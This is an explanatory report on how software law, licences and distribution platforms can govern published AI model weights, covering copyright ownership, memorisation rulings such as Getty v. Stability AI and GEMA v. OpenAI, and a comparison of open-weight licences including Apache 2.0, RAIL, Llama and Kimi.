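# Governing AI model weights through software law, licences and distribution platforms

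## How software is distributed and what changes when the file holds model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A developer stores them in files, and a fairly short program uses them to turn a user's input into text, images or computer code. Some developers keep these files on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, as Meta did with its Llama models, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba did with R1 and Qwen, and OpenAI did with two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone who downloads the published files can run the model, change it and pass it on without contacting the developer again.

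Software has been distributed this way for decades, and law and custom now govern it through copyright licences, terms of service, hosting sites' rules and export controls. People who want some control over published models use the same tools. How well these tools suit models depends first on what a weight file is.

### Source code, compiled code and weights

Programmers write software as source code, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the human-readable instructions that determine how an application works. For many programs, a compiler then translates the source into compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor executes. Compiled code is hard for people to understand. Microsoft sells Windows mostly in compiled form, while the companies and volunteers behind the Linux operating system publish its source. Anyone who has the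 source can rebuild the program and develop it in new directions. Apple built Darwin, the system beneath macOS and iOS, on other people's published source code. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) stresses that Apple could not have done this with compiled programs alone.

Model weights, by contrast, are produced by training. The developer chooses an architecture, the layout of the calculation, and fills it with more or less random numbers, which are the initial weights. For a language model, training code then runs text through the calculation, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People choose the data, the architecture and the training procedure, but not the values of individual weights.

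The resulting file resembles compiled code in that reading the numbers does not reveal why the model answers as it does, but weights are easy to alter, unlike compiled code. A developer with modest means can fine-tune a model, that is, train it a little further on a small set of examples, to take medical notes or write song lyrics. Fine-tuning does not require the original training data, but changing the architecture or training the model afresh requires both the data and the training code, which most publishers of weights keep back. Nobel and colleagues argue that this is why no outsider, however skilled, could have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3.

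None of this makes the file harder to copy. Its size follows from simple arithmetic, which Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, an online tool, sets out: multiply the number of parameters (the weights and a few related numbers) by the storage that each one takes. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes.

Rounding every weight to four bits, or half a byte, reduces the same model to 35 gigabytes. Each weight can then hold only one of sixteen values, so the model loses some accuracy, and real files are slightly larger because they also store scaling factors. On a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, the unrounded file downloads in about three hours and the rounded one in under fifty minutes. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a manual page from the company that runs the best-known site for sharing models, shows a single line of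 code that downloads the weights and loads them, much as a programmer would fetch any other software package.

### What "open" means for a program and for a model

By default, copyright law gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. Even when the source code is published, others need a licence to do any of these things. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the software for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the standard definition and a list of licences that meet it.

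Those licences are either permissive or copyleft. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, requires little more than that users keep the copyright notices. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License that covers Linux, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to put it under the same licence. Copyleft is relevant to model weights because it is the best-known attempt in software to keep terms attached to a work as it passes from one user to the next.

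An open-weight model is a model whose weights the public can download. The term implies nothing about the training data, the code or how permissive the licence is. "Open-source AI" should imply more, but in common use it often doesn't. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that the label overstates how much developers disclose, since a user with only the weights cannot reproduce the model. The Open Source Initiative has published its own Open Source AI Definition, but *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) still finds no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights.

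A derivative model is one made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise changing released weights. This is a technical term and does not mean that a court would call the result a "derivative work" under copyright law, though the similar names have caused some confusion. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) observes that programmers have fairly clear ideas of what it means to modify or link code, whereas the range of things people can derive from a model is much broader. For instance, someone can average the weights of two models into a third, or train a new model on the outputs of an old one, a practice called distillation, which need not copy any weights.

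### Four kinds of control

The most familiar way to control software is by owning the copyright. If a shop sells pirated copies of Windows, Microsoft can sue it for infringement even though the two have no contract, because copyright applies to everyone.

A contract binds a narrower group, generally only the people who made it. Lawyers call this limit privity. A subscriber who accepts a streaming service's terms may promise not to resell access, for example, and the service can hold the subscriber to that promise but generally can't hold a neighbour to it.

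An intermediary can also refuse to distribute lawful software. Apple rejects apps from its App Store under its own rules, and a developer whose app it rejects loses access to most iPhone users without any court ruling.

Public law applies regardless of what the parties own or have agreed to. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York barred the defendants from publishing a program that defeated DVD encryption, because an Act of Congress forbade distributing such tools. The ban applied even though people were giving the program away.

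### One model, five pairs of hands

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these controls. Company A trains a 70-billion-parameter model and publishes the weights under a licence that allows almost everything. Its one use restriction (a term forbidding a named purpose) bars anyone from using the model to monitor individuals without their knowledge. B downloads the model, fine-tunes it to extract names, places and relationships from messy text, and uploads the result to a hosting site. C, a hobbyist who has never visited A's page, finds B's version, compresses it from 140 gigabytes to 35, and uploads it without a licence file. D runs C's version on a server rented from a cloud company and charges customers for access. E, a private investigator, pays D and uses the service to compile files on people without their knowledge.

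Every step in the chain before E's is ordinary business or an ordinary hobby. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that the licences of open models often let outside firms run a model commercially, host it where they like, build it into other services and fine-tune it. E does the one thing that A prohibited, but has never held the weights or seen the licence.

What can A do, or a government that shares A's concern? The optimistic answer is that weights are distributed like software, so law and institutions can govern them like software. That answer packs together at least eight claims:

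1. Someone holds a legal right in the weights. If A owns nothing, A has nothing to license.
2. The licence says what is needed. It must forbid E's conduct in words that a court could apply.
3. The licence binds the person who downloads the model, here B.
4. It reaches later holders: C, who took the file from B, and D, who took it from C.
5. Hosts can refuse a model, and can recognise its altered copies.
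6. The developer can correct a release once a fault comes to light.
7. Other companies, such as D's cloud provider or the firm that processes E's payments, can withhold service.
8. The state may lawfully back all this with duties, export controls or penalties, and constitutional rights do not stand in the way.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Near the top of the chain, ownership and agreement partly substitute for each other. If A owns the weights, someone who copies them outside the licence may infringe A's right whether or not he agreed to anything, and if nobody owns them, A may still have B's promise. That promise does not bind holders further down the chain, so A needs either ownership or a new agreement with each of them. A host or cloud company that is able and willing to refuse the weights can do so even if nobody owns them. Correction is as much a technical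 matter as a legal one, since nobody can recall the copies that others already hold. The optimistic answer could therefore be right for some links of the chain and wrong for others.

### Does the software analogy hold?

Many people who work on software security think that existing software practices largely apply to model weights. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Lai and Spring write that "AI is a type of software system." Their colleagues Cable and Black apply this view to published models in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. CISA had already helped to write security principles for package repositories, the sites such as npm and PyPI from which programmers download ready-made components. Cable and Black want platforms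 that distribute weights to work towards the same principles, while asking what special considerations might apply. They also want tools that trace which components went into a system.

They acknowledge that the fit is incomplete. They separate harms that the person running a model wants, such as a cyberattack, from harms that person would rather avoid, such as a hidden vulnerability, and they accept that malicious users will get round many protections. Software practice helps most where the user and the developer both want to avoid the harm. In the chain above, that describes D, who worries about a backdoor in C's file, but not E.

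The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes the bolder case that AI now needs the practices that made open-source software safer, namely shared tools, open standards, public review and coordinated handling of vulnerabilities. The foundation has an interest in this view because it hosts many open-source projects and is a partner in an industry alliance for open AI tools. Still, it grants that no single developer can control released weights and that modified versions can be difficult to trace, which are serious problems for anyone hoping to govern C and D.

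The fullest case against the analogy comes from an engineer and two law professors. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, start from the reason open source was so easy to understand and regulate: nearly all the value of a program lay in one component, the source code, so the licence on that component settled whether the program was open. They count eight components in an AI system, each of which its makers can open or close by degrees:

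- computing power, including the electricity to run it
- training data
- source code
- weights
- system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour in use
- operational controls and records, such as filters, logs and documentation
- the application through which people use the model
- the human labour behind all of it

Publishing a model's weights determines very little about whether the other seven components are open. Meta, for example, publishes Llama's weights but withholds the training data and training code. On this view, a rule for "open AI" is badly drafted unless it names the component it covers. Nobel and colleagues add that treating openness as all-or-nothing makes a ban look like the natural alternative, though governments never seriously considered banning open-source software as a whole.

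They also object that the motives differ. A movement with an ethical commitment to users' freedom shaped open-source software, whereas large companies release weights to compete, by drawing developers onto their technology and undercutting rivals who charge for access. They add that power over an AI system is more dispersed. Whoever writes a program can make it open source, but an AI system also depends on chip designers, data owners, cloud companies and electricity suppliers, who have their own reasons to share or withhold what they provide.

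In an earlier essay, Nobel and colleagues made a more practical complaint. Open-source projects improve through pull requests, in which outsiders offer changes to the original project, and forks, in which outsiders develop the code separately. They think neither works for a model with open weights and closed data, because outsiders cannot tell how a change will affect the whole model and cannot rebuild it from its ingredients.

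The strongest argument here against governing weights like software is the one about components, though part of the gap it describes comes from developers' choices and not from the nature of weights. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares four established software projects with three models and concludes that AI is not like other open-source software. Yet it rates the licence stability of OLMo, a model whose makers share the training pipeline and documentation, as "clear", the same as Linux, and rates DeepSeek's models and Llama "unclear".

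The argument from motive is weaker. Nobel and colleagues themselves report that 48.7 per cent of respondents to a 2020 survey of open-source contributors were paid by their employers for the work. A licensor's motive for granting a licence also has no effect on whether the licence binds. The complaint about forks and pull requests concerns how well a community can improve a model, which affects whether anyone can correct a release but has little bearing on whether A can sue D.

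CISA has since moved part of the way towards the critics. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), the agency now advises organisations to evaluate "open source" AI differently from open-source software. The guidance still treats open-weight models as software, but where the training data and training process are unavailable, it advises organisations to treat the system as proprietary software with incomplete provenance.

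The objection about power may even support the opposite conclusion. If large models need scarce chips that most people must rent, the companies renting them out have a hold over D that no one ever had over a person running Linux on an old laptop. C's work weakens that hold, because a model a quarter of the size runs on cheaper machines, which more people own outright.

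## Whether anyone owns model weights

If a company holds copyright in its model weights, anyone who wants to copy them needs its permission, even someone who has never seen the licence. Without copyright, the company has only a contract, which that person never agreed to.

The American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) shows how much this can matter. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project for controlling model railways. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product and removed the authors' names and copyright notices, which the licence required users to keep. The trial court thought Katzer had at most broken a contract. That would have left Jacobsen with very little, because contract damages compensate for lost money and he was giving the files away. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user kept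 the notices, so anyone who removed them had no permission to copy and infringed the copyright. A copyright owner can seek stronger remedies for infringement, such as an injunction.

Lawyers call a term like Jacobsen's a condition, because the permission depends on it. A covenant is a promise the user makes alongside the permission. A user who breaks a covenant still has permission to copy, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

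In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, limited when breaking a licence term infringes copyright. MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft while its owner was away. Blizzard's terms banned bots, and Blizzard argued that players who used one infringed its copyright each time their computers loaded the game into memory. The court held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the permission depends on that term and the forbidden conduct has some connection with the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the work. It found that the ban was only a covenant, a promise on which the permission did not depend, and that playing with a bot had no connection with Blizzard's exclusive rights.

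A's ban on secret monitoring looks much more like Blizzard's ban on bots than like Jacobsen's notice requirement, because compiling files on people is not an act of copying. C's upload without a licence file is closer to what Katzer did, if A made keeping the file a condition of the licence. So even if A owned its weights, copyright would help it more against C's upload than against E's secret monitoring.

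### The American case against ownership

It is doubtful that A owns the weights at all. The fullest argument against ownership is Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), which begins with authorship. Under American law only a human can be an author, and in 2023 the US Copyright Office applied that rule to texts and pictures made with generative AI. The Office asks whether a human had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its traditional elements of authorship. In its view, someone who types a prompt is like a client instructing a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think a developer is in much the same position with the weights. The developer's contribution may be even more remote than the prompter's, since training sets the individual numbers.

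The courts have supported the general rule. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his machine had made by itself, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). But Thaler claimed no human contribution, so his defeat does not settle how much is enough. The Office was also writing about what models produce, not the models themselves.

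A developer could argue that choosing the data, architecture and training schedule makes the weights the developer's own work, just as a photographer's choices do for a photograph. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a portrait of Oscar Wilde was the photographer's own work because he had arranged the pose, costume and light, even though no photographer places each grain of silver on the plate. The comparison is difficult because Sarony's choices are visible in the picture, while a developer's choices appear mainly in how the model behaves. Running the same training again from a different random start would produce different numbers but a model that behaves much as before. The developer therefore mostly controls the model's behaviour, and copyright does not protect how something functions.

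Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act contains that exclusion, which denies copyright to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" or the like, whatever form it takes. Henderson and Lemley think that weights are probably functional in this way. On its own, this is the weaker part of their case, because copyright protects computer programs even though all of them are functional. They acknowledge that in most of the software cases the defendant had copied some functional element, such as an interface, and written new code for the rest, whereas people who download a model copy the whole file.

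What a model does can be written down in more than one way, so protection can't be refused on the separate ground that only one way exists. In a standard network, anyone can reorder the units inside a hidden layer, along with their connections, and get a different file that gives the same answers. A layer of four units has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such orderings, and a layer of several thousand has astronomically many. But no human chose among them, so it is still unresolved whether the weights have an author.

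The cost of training does not help the developer either. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about an alphabetical telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that copyright in a compilation of facts requires at least a modicum of creativity in its selection or arrangement. Hard work alone is not enough, and by the same logic neither is spending many millions of dollars on a training run. *Feist* also weakens the fallback argument that weights are a compilation of the training data. Many developers start from an existing web scrape, such as Common Crawl, and filter it automatically. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything available and filtering it by machine is creative enough.

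### Compiled code, the strongest reply

Copyright already protects some files that people can hardly read and that nobody wrote digit by digit. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), Franklin copied Apple's operating system to make a compatible computer and argued that copyright could not protect object code, or compiled code. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it could, and rejected the argument that an operating system is merely a method of operation. A weight file is also a long string of numbers for a machine to use. The Copyright Act also defines a computer program broadly, as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to bring about a certain result.

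Henderson and Lemley answer that object code derives from source code that a person wrote. The programmer's expression survives compilation, whereas weights are not converted from any text that the developer wrote.

Some engineers describe the training code and the data as together forming the source code, and training as the compiler. In this comparison, the data is most of the source code, because the same training code can produce a medical model or a chess model depending on the data. Other people wrote nearly all of that data, so if weights were a translation of it, the rights in them would belong largely to the novelists, journalists and programmers whose work went into training. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers have every reason not to argue this, because copyright owners make the same argument when they sue developers.

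The developer of a large model trained on scraped text probably has no American copyright in the weights to license. Henderson and Lemley qualify this conclusion with "likely" and "in most cases", and developers still write as if they hold copyright. Meta's Llama 3 licence refers to "Meta's ownership of Llama Materials", and Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted its first Llama model without permission. But as of 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, so judges have had little occasion to test developers' claims of ownership.

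The short program that runs the weights is easier to own, since people write it. But owning it doesn't give A much control, because many interchangeable programs can load the same weights. If A used an unusual file format to tie its weights to its own program, others could work out the format and write a substitute program. Henderson and Lemley read *Google v. Oracle* (2021) as allowing this. In that case, the Supreme Court found that copying parts of a programming interface was fair use.

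### Hand edits, curated data and adapters

Suppose that an engineer at A edits some of the weights directly. Researchers can change a particular fact or behaviour without retraining the whole model. Henderson and Lemley mention such edits as a partial exception, while noting that training still produces most of what the model does. But the engineer usually specifies only the desired change, and an algorithm works out the new numbers. The case for authorship is stronger for weights made with Google DeepMind's Tracr, a research tool that compiles small programs written by people into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Those weights do derive from human writing, much as Apple's object code did, but nobody builds commercial models this way.

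If a court did find authorship in some edits, it would probably protect only those edits. The Copyright Office took that approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures, registering the book as a compilation but refusing protection for the individual images. Partial protection could still help A against B, who copies the edits along with everything else, but it would help less against someone who removed them.

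If A's staff choose every item in the training set by hand, say three thousand letters from an archive, the selection might well be creative enough to satisfy *Feist*. A would then have a copyright in the selection of letters in the dataset, which A may never have published. But someone who copies the weights does not obviously copy that selection, because the weights file contains no list of letters and a court would struggle to find it "substantially similar" to one.

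Henderson and Lemley discuss a more devious plan, in which the developer writes its own text and trains the model until it memorises that text. Anyone who copied the model would then also copy the text, and the developer could set terms for copying it. Henderson and Lemley consider this technically dubious and doubt that any developer would try it, because the developer would have to argue that models contain copies of what they memorise. The Sixth Circuit rejected a similar tactic in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), when it would not let a printer company use copyright in a short program on its toner cartridges to keep rival cartridges out.

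Adapters raise a separate problem. A common way to fine-tune a model, called low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a small extra file. For a weight matrix W, the adapter holds two thin matrices, B and A, and the program uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, the adapter needs only

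(4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536 numbers,

which is 256 times fewer. The adapter's maker has no better claim to authorship than A, since training also sets those numbers. The file contains none of A's weights, though, so even if A owned them, someone who distributed only the adapter might not be copying anything of A's.

A could cite *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), in which the Ninth Circuit held that files describing new levels for Duke Nukem 3D infringed the game's copyright even though they contained none of its artwork. But the court reasoned that the new levels continued the story of the game's hero, whereas an adapter doesn't continue a story.

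### European rights, patents and secrecy

Under the European Union's 1996 Database Directive, a company that invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it for fifteen years, even if making the database took no creativity. The United States has no such right. A right based on investment would suit weights, which cost a great deal and show little human authorship, but this one probably does not cover them. The Directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can access individually, and the EU's Court of Justice asks whether the items keep their informative value when separated. A single weight has no informative value on its own. The Court also held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that investment in creating data does not count, unlike investment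 in collecting existing data, and training creates the weights. The right also belongs only to makers based in the Union, which excludes a developer in California or Hangzhou.

British law comes closest to giving A what it wants. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, as enacted, covers literary and other works generated by a computer without a human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author, which fits a company organising a training run fairly well. A court would still have to accept that a file of weights is a literary work and that it is original. Originality is a difficult test to meet because British courts now look for an author's free and creative choices, and a computer-generated work by definition has no human author to make them. The government consulted in December 2024 on whether to abolish the provision,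 so it is a poor basis for a licence meant to last for years.

Like copyright, a patent binds people who have no contract with its owner, but it also binds those who arrive at the same invention independently. It could cover a new architecture or a faster way to run a model. It is unlikely to cover the weights themselves, since the Federal Circuit held in *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014) that a mere collection of data is not patentable. Inventors can apply up to a year after publication in the United States, but in Europe they generally must apply before publishing. A developer who releases a model under Apache 2.0 also grants users a licence to patents that cover the release, which gives up most of the control that a patent would bring.

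Trade secrecy suits weights best, as long as the developer keeps them private. The law protects valuable information that is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and the owner does not have to show authorship. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore sue an employee who took the weights of an unreleased model. Publishing the weights ends the protection, and in practice so does a gated release that gives access to anyone who clicks "accept". A developer can keep its data and training methods secret after it publishes the weights, but that does not control what others do with the file.

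### Other people's works inside the weights

Someone else may own rights in a model's weights even if its developer does not. Models can memorise parts of their training data well enough to reproduce them, and copyright owners have begun to argue that a model that can reproduce a song contains a copy of it.

Getty Images, which owns a large collection of photographs, brought a database right claim in London against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The database right claim fell away at the same time, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The remaining copyright issue was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model. In November 2025 the High Court held that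 an intangible thing like a model can be an "article" for this purpose. But as Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) explains, the judge found that the weights reflected learned patterns and features and never stored the images' visual information, so the model was not an infringing copy.

Getty argues for a wider reading of the statute, in which something can be an "infringing copy" without containing an actual copy. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Tobitt (2025) quotes her remark that the point could have far-reaching effects on "intangible articles such as software more generally". According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), the case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

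A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court decided a case over song lyrics brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", as translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It thought it unnecessary to settle how memorisation works in detail, and the models produced the lyrics without any deceptive prompting. The EU's exception for text and data mining lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that this exception covers the copying needed to assemble training data, but not the memorised lyrics in the model. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to MME (2026).

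The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose model generates music. Conventus Law reports that Suno's argument that its model was too small to store its training data did not persuade the court, because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six particular works. The court did not require an exact copy, because audio models discard detail by design, and it considered what the model had kept of a work rather than how much. It relied on evidence that short, open-ended prompts reproduced substantial parts of the songs. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that the court treated storing the model on German servers as an infringement in itself. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the judges ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany. In August, Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second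 transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) cautioned that the judgment was not final and that OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

The London and Munich rulings are hard to reconcile as general statements about weights, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* puts them on opposite sides. But part of the difference comes from the evidence. The Munich judges had lyrics that the model had produced on request, while the London judge found that the weights before her held no images.

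A test proposed for American law would fit both results. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think this test would be unsatisfying as policy but is the most likely reading of current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the American cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared. By their account, American courts have not yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. Judges in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta* rejected a different, broader claim, that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data.

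The EU's Court of Justice could eventually settle the matter for its member states, though probably not in *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach it. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advises the Court to declare the questions about training inadmissible, since nothing indicates that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He discusses the trained model "in itself", but among questions that he calls hypothetical and sometimes answers only provisionally (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The Court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EuGH-Gutachten*.

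If the Munich reasoning survives on appeal, anyone who downloads an open-weight model that has memorised a lyric will be making another copy of the lyric. B, C and D could each infringe in Germany by storing the file there, and A's licence would not protect them, because A cannot license a song it does not own. C's compression might not help either, because the court in the Suno case did not require an exact copy. A songwriter might then be the only person with a property right in anything in the file. The songwriter could have the model removed from German servers because it had memorised a chorus, but would have no particular reason to care about E's surveillance.

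## What open-weight licences permit and forbid

Even if A can hold other people to its licence, that only helps A if the licence forbids what E did. Many developers choose licences that forbid almost nothing, following a rule that open-source programmers settled on in the 1990s.

### Why open-source licences don't restrict use

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source does not allow a licence to discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour, and it gives business and genetic research as examples of fields. A developer therefore can't release software as open source under a licence that bars armies or animal-testing laboratories from using it.

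The Initiative's main reason was that it wanted companies to use open source and feared licences that would shut them out. Restrictions also accumulate. Debian, a version of Linux, consists of tens of thousands of packages by different authors. If each author banned a few uses, anyone running Debian would have to obey all the bans.

Bans are also hard to write in terms that other people can apply. In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford released software for JSON, a data format, under the MIT licence with an added sentence requiring that it "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Debian classes that licence as non-free. Crockford has said that he gave IBM and its "minions" permission to do evil after IBM's lawyers asked him for an exemption because they couldn't vouch for the company's customers.

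The case against the rule is that someone who can foresee an abuse should not have to assist it. In 2018 a maintainer of Lerna, a tool for JavaScript programmers, barred named companies that worked with the US immigration enforcement agency from using it, but the project reversed the change within days. A year later Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights, but few software projects adopted it.

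AI developers had stronger reasons to break with the rule. A language model can contribute far more to a fraud than a library that sorts numbers, for example by writing all of the fraudster's letters. Developers also had money at stake, because training a large model is expensive and a cloud company can download the result and sell access to it in competition with them. Database companies had already faced this problem, and it led MongoDB to give up open-source licensing in 2018.

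### Seven licences side by side

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Who needs a separate agreement | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Nobody | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Nobody | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files |
| OpenMDW 1.0 | None | Nobody | Keep the licence text and notices |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | A list attached to the licence | Nobody | Pass the list on |
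| Llama 4 | A list in a separate policy | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Pass the licence on, display "Built with Llama" |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | A list in a separate policy | Nobody | Pass the restrictions on |
| Kimi K3 | Unlawful uses only | Larger companies that sell access to models | Display "Kimi K3" on very large products |

### Licences that allow any use

The MIT licence is under 200 words long and lets people deal in the software "without restriction". Apache 2.0 is much longer, partly because it also licenses patents and withdraws that patent licence from anyone who sues over the work. Neither lets a model's original developer ban its use for secret monitoring. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* explains that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights in section 2 and lists every condition on redistribution in section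 4, and that none of those conditions concerns what the user does with the work. Apache does let people put their own terms on versions they have modified, so someone who modifies the model could add a ban that the original developer left out.

Alibaba tries to combine a permissive licence with a usage policy. It releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes the policy on its website, but the models' cards (their description pages on Hugging Face) don't mention the policy. Someone who downloads Qwen without visiting Alibaba's site gets a broad licence and no notice that the policy exists. If the two conflict, the licence is likely to prevail.

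The Linux Foundation drafted OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights, because software licences don't mention much of what a model release contains. According to the Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025), Apache 2.0 leaves it unclear whether weights can be licensed at all under the usual understanding of software rights, and what rights users have in a model's outputs. OpenMDW grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. It covers whatever the developer chose to release and places no conditions on outputs. White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, adds that OpenMDW has no field-of-use restrictions and that anyone who starts a patent suit over the materials loses the licence.

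These broad grants reassure a cautious user but don't help a developer in A's position. Doubt about ownership harms a developer only if they want to refuse permission for something.

### Licences that forbid purposes

Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, grant broad permission but forbid a list of uses. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under one in July 2022, and Stable Diffusion came out a month later under another, CreativeML Open RAIL-M. The Stable Diffusion licence forbids using the model to break the law, exploit children, spread falsehoods to harm others, harass people, discriminate in several specified ways, or make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. It also forbids using the model to give medical advice or to produce information for use in law enforcement, the courts, or immigration and asylum cases.

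Other developers have adapted the list to their own concerns. SIL International's *SIL-AI-RAIL-M* is for models of indigenous languages and is meant to prevent uses that might harm the communities that speak them. DeepSeek reused much of the wording in its own licence, but dropped the bans on medical advice and law enforcement and added one on military use "in any way". *open source ai discovery*, the Open Source Initiative's 2025 study of how developers release "open" models, quotes this licence. DeepSeek has since released other models, including R1, under the MIT licence.

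Meta lists its prohibited uses in a separate document, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to. The policy prohibits many of the same uses as RAIL but is more specific about weapons, illegal drugs, critical infrastructure and malware. It also forbids users to remove the model's safety measures or pass off its output as human work.

Meta also does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, to people living in the European Union or companies based there. Because this rule discriminates between users, the licence would fail the open-source definition even if Meta removed every ban on particular uses.

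Google had a similar policy for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, until 2026. The terms for Gemma 1 to 3 incorporate a Prohibited Use Policy, and they count a model as a derivative of Gemma if it was trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) promised developers that they could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", and another Google announcement presented the change as a response to feedback. Google announced no change for the earlier models, which people had downloaded more than 400 million times. The licence therefore allows someone whose project breaks the Gemma 3 policy to use the newer and more capable Gemma 4 instead.

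### Licences that limit large companies

The best-known limit on a licensee's size is in Meta's Llama licences. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Meta released the model must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse. A company that passes the threshold later does not have to ask. The clause therefore affects only a few companies that were already very large, most of them Meta's competitors, and it does not restrict what anyone uses the model for.

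Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, began with a lighter condition. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a "modified MIT" licence, whose one added sentence required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Programmers call such a licence badgeware. Stef, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked the Open Source Initiative's mailing list about the clause because some people online thought it incompatible with the definition of open source. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), calls projects under such terms neither open source nor MIT.

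The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, no longer mentions MIT. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, the licence keeps the display rule and adds a clause about "Model as a Service", which means giving other people access to a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A company that offers such a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have total revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3, of more than $20 million over any twelve months. That averages about $1.7 million a month, one-twelfth of the monthly revenue that triggers the display rule. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners.

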